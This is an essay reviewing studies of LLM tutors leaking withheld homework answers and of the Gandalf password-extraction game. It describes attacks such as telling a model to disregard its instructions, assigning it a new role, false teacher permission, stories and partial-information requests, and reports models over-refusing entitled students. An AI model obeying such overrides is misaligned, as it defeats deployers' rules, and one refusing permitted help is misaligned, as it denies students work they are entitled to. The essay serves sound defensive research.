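Even a small chance of leaking the answer adds up if the student keeps asking. Suppose a tutor has a 5% chance of giving the answer on each turn, and the turns are independent. The student then gets the answer within five turns 23% of the time, within ten turns 40% of the time, and within 20 turns 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). To keep the 20-turn figure below 5%, the designer would need to reduce the chance per turn to about 0.26%, or one in 390.

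Turns in a conversation are not independent, because the model reads everything that came before. This can help the student get the answer, because hints accumulate, and a tutor that has already worked out every intermediate quantity has little left to withhold except the final sum. It may also make the answer harder to get, since a model that has refused five times may continue the pattern.

Leaks may also depend on the problem. Suppose a tutor leaks immediately on 5% of problems and never on the others. Its average chance of leaking on the first turn is still 5%, but asking 20 times doesn't increase the chance of a leak. In *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, Kadir (2026) tested a set of safeguards on 40 problems, and six of the eight leaks that got past them concerned the same problem.

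The timing of GPT-5's leaks also suggests that students who had not extracted the answer early had less chance of doing so later. If the chance of a leak were small and constant from turn to turn, leaks in a 20-turn conversation should come at around turn 10 on average, but GPT-5's came at around turn 5. There were only about 11 leaks, however, so this could be luck.

Kadir found that, without safeguards, 22 of 320 single-message attacks (7%) led to a leak, compared with 20 of 160 attacks (12.5%) spread over an average of three turns. If three independent attempts were made at the single-message rate, at least one would succeed 19% of the time, so persistence helped, but less than this simple calculation predicts. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of attacks also used different methods, which may account for some of the difference.

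*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger effect. Across 11 models, "pedagogical harm" rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in conversations that gradually escalated. These percentages are not leakage rates, and the rise was the largest among the paper's 11 categories of harm. Average harm across the categories rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject.

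Opening a new chat for each attempt makes the attempts more nearly independent, because it removes the earlier refusals. It also removes the hints the student has accumulated, and it won't help on a problem where the tutor reliably withholds the answer.

### When the student should get the answer

Zhao and colleagues treated every disclosure as a failure. Zhao, Yu and colleagues instead defined when a tutor may answer. They drew up a map of 211 concepts in linear algebra that shows which ones depend on which. They then combined 1,786 questions with imaginary students who had mastered different concepts, which produced 9,087 student-question pairs. Their rule is:

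*The tutor may give the answer only if the student has mastered every concept the question requires, including all the prerequisites of those concepts.*

If even one is missing, the tutor should withhold the answer and ask about a missing concept that the student is ready to learn.

Suppose two vectors each have length 2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, and the student must find the projection of the first onto the second. Dividing the dot product, 2 × 2 × cos 60° = 2, by the square of the second vector's length, 4, gives 1/2, so the projection is half the second vector. If the student understands lengths and dot products but not projections, the tutor should ask a question about projections. If the student has mastered all three, the tutor can give the answer, because another routine calculation would teach the student little.

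Some teachers would disagree, since a teacher may set routine exercises so that students practise what they already know. The tutor in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* follows almost the opposite policy, giving less help to students with higher mastery so that they have to struggle productively. Neither study tested how its policy affects real students' learning. But any policy of this kind lets researchers measure over-refusal, which they cannot do if every answer counts as a leak.

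The researchers tested the models on 200 randomly chosen pairs, three times each. The tutor's instructions listed which concepts the student had and had not mastered. The student then either asked normally or used one of two attacks. One told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and never refuse, and the other gave it a new role in which only the final answer mattered. In this selection of the results, "worst case" means the more successful of the two attacks, and the last column shows refusals of normal requests from students entitled to an answer:

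| Model | Withheld when it should, normal request | Withheld when it should, worst case | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 24% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen3-80B | 99% | 0% | 99% |

A model's performance on normal requests was a very poor predictor of its performance under attack. GPT-5 withheld the answer less often than any other model when students asked normally, but more often than any other when they attacked. The paper gives two figures for GPT-5's performance on normal requests, 91% and 100%, so differences of a few points between models probably mean little.

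The last three rows show why a high withholding rate can be misleading. Qwen3-80B withheld the answer from almost everyone, including 99% of the students entitled to it, but gave it to almost everyone when attacked. It had the list of mastered concepts in both cases but seems to have followed whichever instruction was more forceful. Over-refusal occurred mostly in smaller models, though not in all of them. GPT-5 mini never refused an entitled student, but its withholding rate fell from 95% to 36% in the worst case.

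The true worst case is lower for at least one model. In tests of four further attacks, restrictions on how the model could reply cut Claude Opus 4.5's withholding rate to 6%, while GPT-5's rate never fell below 74%.

They also tried falsely claiming to have mastered the prerequisites, as a real student might well do. This rarely worked. Claude Opus 4.5 still withheld the answer 94% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 94% to 74%. The models probably resisted because their instructions stated what the student had not mastered. A tutor without that information would have less reason to doubt the student.

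### A gate outside the tutor

Zhao, Yu and colleagues then took the decision away from the tutor. In their design, a language model breaks the question into steps and names the concept each one requires. A short program compares those concepts with the student's list. If any are missing, the question goes to a model instructed to teach. Otherwise, it goes to a model instructed to answer.

This solved the problem of over-refusal. Every model they tested now answered all the entitled students who asked normally. Worst-case withholding also improved, though not equally:

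| Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 39% |
| Qwen3-80B | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 1% |

The gate increased the amount of text the models processed by only about 20%. It didn't stop every leak because each model still received the student's whole message, including the attack. The teaching model could still solve the problem, and the weakest models followed the attacker's instructions. The first model could also miss a concept that a question required, and the program would then let the student have the answer.

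The gate depends on an accurate record of what the student knows. The imaginary students each had one, but in a real course it has to be estimated, and a student whose lucky guesses inflated the estimate might get the answers to harder questions.

The system in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* separates the decision more strictly by using ordinary code to limit how much help each reply may give. The code uses only stored information about the student and never reads the student's message, so the student can't raise the limit by arguing for more help. The limit has eight levels, from encouragement to a full solution, and only the instructor can unlock the last.

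The tutor still reads the student's message and could exceed its limit, so a filter removes long pieces of code. Another model, which also doesn't see the student's message, compares risky drafts with the limit. Only this model can catch solutions written in plain prose, because the filter misses them. In automated tests with scripted students, including one who repeatedly demanded code and one who claimed to have a teaching assistant's permission, the system met all its targets. Its developer had tuned it over several rounds of such tests, so a student with a new trick might do better.

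### What counts as a leak

Leakage rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers define leakage differently. Zhao and colleagues counted only the final answer. Kadir also counted the decisive calculation and any hint so narrow that the student no longer had to find the key step. In the triangle example, the question "What is 180 − 115?" would not count as a leak under Zhao and colleagues' definition but might under Kadir's.

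Kadir used the stricter definition to test a tutor running on Gemini 3.5, a newer model than any in the two main studies. Three other language models judged its replies to 599 prompts. A majority found a leak in 181 replies (30%), and at least one judge found a leak in 392 (65%).

In the later test with 480 attacks, the three judges read the same conversations and flagged 275, 41 and 16 of them. The tutor's leakage rate before safeguards was therefore 57%, 9% or 3%, depending on the judge. All three judges were Gemini models with the same instructions, so a different company's model might have disagreed even more.

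Three people then rated a sample of the conversations and, by majority vote, found leaks in 48 of 236. The automatic judges, also by majority vote, had flagged only about five of those 48, though they rarely raised a false alarm. The human raters often disagreed with each other, so their verdict is an imperfect standard. The judge that Zhao and colleagues used agreed much better with human annotators, presumably because recognising a final number is easier than deciding whether a hint has given away the key step.

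Kadir also tested safeguards that replace a suspect reply with a prepared hint. The strictest version reduced majority-flagged leaks from 181 to zero, but it replaced 581 of the 599 replies. The average helpfulness score fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2. A program that gave prepared hints for every prompt, without a language model, also had no majority-flagged leaks and scored slightly higher, at 1.37, so the strictest safeguard left little reason to use a chatbot.

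A less strict combination of safeguards did better against the 480 attacks, cutting leaks from 42 to 8 with a smaller loss of helpfulness (0.19 points). Half of the remaining leaks came from one method, in which the student repeatedly asked questions that in effect halved the range containing the answer, and each reply revealed very little.

### Other tutors and current products

The most effective type of pressure depends on the tutor. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, tested Qwen3-8B with simulated students who kept up one strategy for up to 16 turns. They measured how often the tutor stopped guiding the student, which includes giving the answer, explaining too much and ignoring a misconception. Direct requests worked best, at 68%, and emotional pressure worst, at 33%.

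The earlier finding that direct requests were among the weakest attacks was an average across models, so it may not conflict with this result. Direct requests had also worked well on the small Qwen2.5 tutor, which is closer in size to Qwen3-8B. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found similar variation between two leading models when students pressed them to agree with a misconception. A designer therefore has to test the particular model rather than rely on a published ranking of attacks.

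Shao and colleagues also found that some defences caused more over-refusal than others. With instructions alone, the maths tutor failed in 68% of conversations and over-refused in 6%. Filtering and regenerating its replies cut failures to 45% but raised over-refusal to 10%. Their own method, which trains the model to keep guiding the student, reduced failures to 32% and over-refusal to 2%.

The products students use are much harder to test. Zhao, Yu and colleagues could not reach ChatGPT's study mode through the programming interface that researchers normally use to send thousands of messages. They instead used Google's published tutoring instructions and a widely shared prompt said to resemble study mode. OpenAI's real instructions may be better or worse, and the company can change them at any time.

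*TeachLM* (2025) reports a more direct but informal test. The researchers held dozens of conversations by hand with the learning modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the modes gave away answers, among other weaknesses. They did not publish a leakage rate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, as well as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the percentages for those three models can't be taken as the leakage rates of today's study modes.

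## Where the tutoring evidence applies to chatbots and where it does not

The experiments with simulated students measure what a determined attacker can get out of an AI tutor. Predicting what real students will do requires evidence about people, and the longest record of that comes from older tutoring systems. Tompkins and colleagues think this record still applies, concluding that students in their cybersecurity course sought help in ways researchers had documented before language models existed. The evidence that the older findings still apply is stronger for some than for others.

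### Findings that seem to carry over

The best-supported similarity between tutoring systems and chatbots is that students try the easiest route first. Tompkins and colleagues saw no systematic attempts to engineer prompts that would get round the AI tutor's instructions. The students were learning to attack websites by hiding commands in ordinary input, so they were better equipped than most to try this. Those who wanted the solution mostly just asked for it, and some asked again if the tutor refused. One student sent six slightly different requests until the tutor had given enough information for a solution. Another, when the tutor asked what they had tried so far, replied "yes i tried" and asked for the commands again.

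*From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration* (2026) describes an even easier method, in which the student keeps typing "idk" until the chatbot gives the answer. This closely resembles clicking through hints. But the paper compares two tutors on 24 pairs of dialogues, so it shows how a tutor can respond to the trick, not how often students use it.

Blocking one route to an answer also seems to move some students to another. A few of Murray and VanLehn's students got round a delay by triggering automatic hints, and a student with a strict chatbot can open a different one. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory Python course to four assistants, none of which was supposed to write complete solutions. Two assistants replied only with guiding questions, and the other two gave brief explanations.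 One assistant of each kind had access to the exercise and the student's code as well as the chat, and the other had access only to the chat.

Overall, 15% of the students said they had used another chatbot during the tasks. The rate was 23% (only seven students) among those whose assistant could see their code but would only ask questions, and 9% to 15% in the other groups. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Of the 20 students who used another chatbot, 17 complained that the guidance was inadequate. Since all four assistants withheld solutions, the trial can't show how many students would have used another chatbot if their assistant had provided them.

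A minority of students may do most of the probing of chatbots, but this is less certain. In tutoring systems, roughly one student in ten gamed the system frequently, while many more did it occasionally. None of the chatbot studies reports how requests for answers were spread across students, so applying this pattern to chatbots is an inference.

In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 conversations and found that students used chatbots mainly to extract answers, which seems to contradict the idea that answer extraction is limited to a minority. But they scored every message on a scale from exploring the subject to seeking a solution, so a request for a template counts as solution-seeking along with a demand for the answer. The 3.5% figure from the cybersecurity course counts only messages requesting the full solution. For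 similar reasons, studies of tutoring systems disagreed about how often students gamed them.

Kobler and colleagues also found that the setting predicted students' behaviour better than their preferences or the chatbot's design did. When the chatbot was optional, 59% of the semester's interactions were in a single exam week. When it was part of the coursework, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word. This resembles Baker's finding that the lesson can matter more than the student. But the course that encouraged students to use AI for all their work had an unrestricted assistant, which may explain some of the difference.

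The features that help honest students also give away answers. In a tutoring system, these features are the last hint and the immediate marking of each step. For chatbots, the evidence comes mostly from simulated students, who easily extracted programs from tutors that had to supply pieces of code to help. In a biochemistry course, one of the tutors Kobler and colleagues studied would give answers when students pressed it. Its conversations averaged 9 messages, compared with 14.5 for a stricter tutor later in the same course.

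Kobler and colleagues interpret the longer conversations as a sign of deeper engagement, but the length could also mean that students were struggling to get help. In the Python trial, students whose assistant only asked questions and couldn't see their code sent 11.1 messages per problem, while the other groups sent 4 or 5. Students must have used some of the extra messages to describe the problem to an assistant that couldn't see it.

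Finally, reducing help abuse does not necessarily increase learning. Scooter and the Help Tutor changed how students behaved without raising average test scores, and the Python trial gives no evidence that a stricter chatbot teaches better. When Eastwood and colleagues asked students to explain a bug they had fixed, the group that used other chatbots most gave the smallest share of fully correct explanations, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. No chatbot study covered here measured both a fall in extraction attempts and what students learned, so applying this point to chatbots is also an inference.

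*Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) discusses a theory that may explain this, which is that gaming is an extreme way of managing one's own learning. A student who games a step is typically not trying to learn from it. Closing the shortcut doesn't change that, and the student may take the longer route with just as little interest.

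### What a hint sequence can't predict

Every student who clicked to the end of a hint sequence got the answer, because the designers had put it there. Tutoring logs therefore contain no failed attempts to get an answer this way, so they are no basis for predicting how often a request to a withholding assistant will succeed, or what a student will do after a refusal. If a chatbot is told never to give the answer, a student who is stuck and one who wants to copy both have to talk it into breaking its instructions. An attempt to extract the answer is therefore weaker evidence of abuse than rapid clicking was.

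A designer can list everything a student can do in a tutoring system, such as opening a hint, typing an answer or restarting the problem, but nobody can write such a list for a chat. Aleven and colleagues covered the use of help in tutoring systems in about 80 rules. Hazra and colleagues note that most findings on gaming come from systems with a limited range of outputs, and argue that tutors with open-ended responses need new methods of measurement. The low-effort tricks that most students use may still be predictable, but the logs from older tutoring systems contain nothing like an invented teacher's permission or a request to put the answer in a story.

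Students can also get a solution out of a chatbot by repeating the same request. In a typical tutoring system, a student who asks for the first hint twice gets the same hint twice. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may get a refusal in one chat and the solution in another. This low-effort strategy is therefore more effective against a chatbot than against fixed software.

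Students can also share a message that gets a chatbot to reveal an answer. Observers saw students teach each other ways to game the Cognitive Tutors, but a student who learned a trick still had to carry it out on every step. A whole class can copy and paste a message in a minute, though it may not work on the next exercise and might stop working when the provider updates the model. None of the student logs shows how often students share such messages.

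The biggest difference is probably that students can now get the answer from another chatbot. A student using a Cognitive Tutor in 2004 could ask a neighbour or the teacher, but had no other software that would solve the problem on request. A student today has little reason to spend ten minutes arguing with a course assistant, so the rarity of clever attacks in the logs is poor evidence that the assistants' instructions would stop them.

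Easy access to other chatbots also weakens the case for withholding. If a student who is refused an answer goes straight to ChatGPT, they get the answer anyway and miss any explanation the course assistant could have given. Withholding should help more in a supervised classroom where students can't open another chatbot, or for students who chose the restriction to help with self-control. This is an inference too, since the trials so far haven't compared these situations.

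Students don't always leave a tutor because it withholds answers. In the cybersecurity course, 57% of surveyed students stopped using the tutor or used it less over the semester. The most common reason was that it was bad at the harder challenges, and only 13 students said they had switched to other resources, including other chatbots and the course's Discord server. If the same tutor had given answers more freely, it might still have kept few of the students who left.

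An answer extracted from a chatbot may also be wrong. A Cognitive Tutor generates its last hint from the same rules it uses to mark the step, so it will accept the answer in that hint. A chatbot that has no worked solution must solve the problem itself, and a student who doesn't understand the problem can't check its answer. This risk is small for ordinary school exercises, which current models solve reliably. It matters more on unusual problems, especially if nobody marks the work until after the deadline.

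### Rules in the prompt and refusals from training

Companies also tell chatbots to withhold information from users. A shop might give its chatbot the lowest price the shop can accept and instruct it not to reveal the figure. Many deployers also want to keep the system prompt secret. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) treats system prompt extraction as the same kind of failure as other attacks in which a user's message overrides a higher-priority instruction. A student who persuades an AI tutor to give a withheld answer overrides its instructions in much the same way.

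A chatbot may refuse a request because its developer trained it to, for example by showing the model many requests for help with making a weapon and adjusting it until it declines them. A deployer's rule, by contrast, is only text in the model's input, alongside the user's messages. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) attributes many successful attacks to models' tendency to treat all parts of this input alike.

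Developers try to correct this by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a strong enough system prompt should then block many attacks, but only if the model has learned to follow the hierarchy. The deployer's rule therefore also depends on training, but that training covers obeying deployers in general and probably never included withholding the answer to this particular exercise.

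A rule against giving homework answers also conflicts with much of the model's other training. Solving a maths problem on request is harmless almost everywhere, and developers work hard to make models good at it. It is wrong in a tutoring chat only because the system prompt forbids it, whereas help with a weapon is dangerous in nearly any chat.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. Their tutors mostly resisted requests disguised in a cipher, which general safety training already guards against, but were much more vulnerable to attacks that set two of the model's aims against each other, such as role play. The researchers think this is because safety training covers things like toxic content but not the rules of teaching. They didn't test that directly. A direct test would use the same attack on the same model, once for a dangerous request and once for a homework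 answer.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three points at which a model can fail. Suppose a tutor must not reveal that the third angle of a triangle is 65 degrees. After 40 messages, it may overlook the rule. It may identify the rule but wrongly let a student override it by claiming to have the teacher's permission. Or it may correctly conclude in its private reasoning that it should withhold the answer, but then include "65" in a worked check at the end of its reply. Wording the rule more emphatically might help with the first problem, but only a check on the finished reply would catch the third.

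Adding instructions doesn't always help. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), safety instructions in the system prompt changed the scores of three leading models by between −0.3 and +0.4 points, while external safeguards raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. This comparison probably understates what a prompt can do for a tutor, because leading models already try to act safely without instructions but don't withhold homework answers unless told to.

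External safeguards can have the same weakness as the model they protect. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to check for unsafe content did worse when they had to apply a deployer's own policy. A checker that recognises hate speech well may therefore be poor at deciding whether a hint gives away too much.

### The password game

The best data on people trying to extract one specific item come from Gandalf, a web game run by the security company Lakera. Players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password in its system prompt, and each level protects the password in a different way. More than a million people have played since May 2023. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised version that ran for five weeks in autumn 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

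The game randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three kinds of chatbot. With a general-purpose chatbot, 89.3% of players passed the first level, which had no defence. The pass rate was 62.4% on a level whose prompt contained a single sentence forbidding disclosure, and 0.7% on the final level, which combined all the defences.

Pfister and colleagues also report that 24.4% of players passed all three of the levels in between, but this doesn't fit their other figures. If it were right, players would have solved at least 2.25 levels on average, but the reported averages for the three models are 1.50, 1.73 and 1.95. Fewer than 24.4% probably reached the final level, so a larger share of those who did must have beaten it. The 0.7% figure doesn't depend on the 24.4%.

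The table shows the results for GPT-4 as a general-purpose chatbot. The last two columns come from harmless test messages that the researchers sent to the same defences:

| Defence | Players who never got the password | Prompts per successful player | Ordinary messages wrongly refused | Borderline messages wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence rule | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| One-sentence rule and a word filter | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
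| One-sentence rule and a second model as checker | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed rule | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Long rule, filter and checker | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

Four out of five players beat the one-sentence rule, usually within a few attempts, so getting past a short instruction takes no special skill. The long rule, which described tricks players might use and gave examples, stopped almost everyone. So a prompt is not always a weak defence, though this one took more work than a typical deployer might put in. Pfister and colleagues say they spent more effort on the long rule than on the checker, so the table isn't a fair ranking of types of defence.

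The combined defence appears weaker than the long rule alone because only players who had beaten every other level could try it. The failure rates also include players who got bored and left. The three models are several generations old, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to current chatbots, though the tactics players try may change more slowly.

Pfister and colleagues sorted the attacks by type. Against general-purpose chatbots, the most successful types included asking for partial information, referring to the password indirectly, and asking for a story or poem about it. Telling the model to ignore its instructions worked only about 20% of the time.

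Requests for partial information are one of the most effective ways of attacking Gandalf, and they are harder for a tutor to guard against. The designer of a password game can forbid every clue, as the long rule did, but a tutor has to give clues to be useful. It therefore has to try to stop before the clues add up to the answer.

Narrower chatbots were harder to beat. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general-purpose chatbot, 1.37 against one that could only discuss wizards and 1.28 against one that could only summarise text. A tutor for a single exercise is also narrow, but it may not get the same protection. A chatbot about wizards can treat any mention of the password as off topic, but a tutor can't do the same with the answer to the exercise it is there to discuss.

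### The cost to other users

To measure how much each defence hindered ordinary users, Pfister and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts from an existing dataset and 60 that they wrote themselves. The 60 were legitimate but likely to trigger a defence, such as a question about how to protect a password. Everyone who plays Gandalf is an attacker, so the study had real attackers but used these prompts in place of ordinary users.

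With the combined defence, GPT-4 wrongly refused about 2% of the ordinary messages and 26% of the borderline ones. The word filter caused most of these refusals because it blocked any message that contained "password" or "secret". Students' messages to a tutor are more like the borderline set, since almost every sensible question about an exercise is close to its answer. A defence that seems harmless in a test with general questions could therefore be very irritating in a lesson.

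GPT-4's typical reply to a harmless message was also about 15% shorter with the long rule than with no rule. Shorter replies aren't necessarily worse, but a deployer who counted only refusals would miss the change.

The password also appeared in replies to people who hadn't asked for it. When the password was IMPECCABLE, a reply to a harmless question about a band praised its "impeccable musicianship". With GPT-4, this kind of slip occurred in 5.0% of replies under the long rule, while 1.8% of replies with no rule contained the password in any form. Some of these were probably coincidences, since the passwords were ordinary words. But repeatedly mentioning something in order to forbid it may make a model more likely to use it, which is a reason to keep a worked solution out of the prompt if the tutor can work without it.

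Pfister and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a chatbot ended the session after three suspicious messages. With the combined defence, this would have stopped 75% of the successful attacks that no individual defence had caught. Suppose an honest student sends ten messages, each with the same independent chance of being flagged. Fewer than one such student in a thousand would be locked out at the 1.9% rate for ordinary messages, but about half would be at the 26.3% rate for borderline messages. A lockout would be a poor choice for a tutor, though it might make sense for a bank's chatbot.

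### Students and skilled attackers

Gandalf's players and the students in the cybersecurity course behaved very differently, although both chatbots were instructed to withhold something. The players used dozens of prompts on the harder levels and tried disguises, stories and foreign languages, while the students mostly asked, repeated themselves or gave up. The players wanted to get around those instructions, enjoyed it, and could get the password only from the chatbot. The students wanted to finish their coursework, and their tutor had no stored solution to reveal.

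If this explanation is right, student records are a reasonable guide to chatbots that withhold things people can easily get elsewhere. Gandalf is a better guide to chatbots that withhold something only the deployer has, such as a discount code or a confidential price. No study has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of chatbot.

Tompkins and colleagues suggest that guiding questions and light auditing of students' messages may be enough in practice. These measures seem reasonable for a course like theirs, but it would be a mistake to rely on them against people who make money from what they extract. A skilled attacker can automate thousands of attempts, practise on a similar model in private and write messages that look innocent to an auditor. Zhao, Yu and colleagues didn't test attacks that need access to a model's internal workings, because they thought students were unlikely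 to use them.

A single success also does less damage in tutoring. If 0.7% of students get the answer out of a tutor, the rest still have to do the exercise unless someone shares the answer. But if a password protects every user's account, the defence fails completely once one attacker gets it. If 100 independent attackers each have a 0.7% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50% (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰), and with 1,000 attackers it is 99.9%. Deployers shouldn't put a secret that valuable in the prompt.
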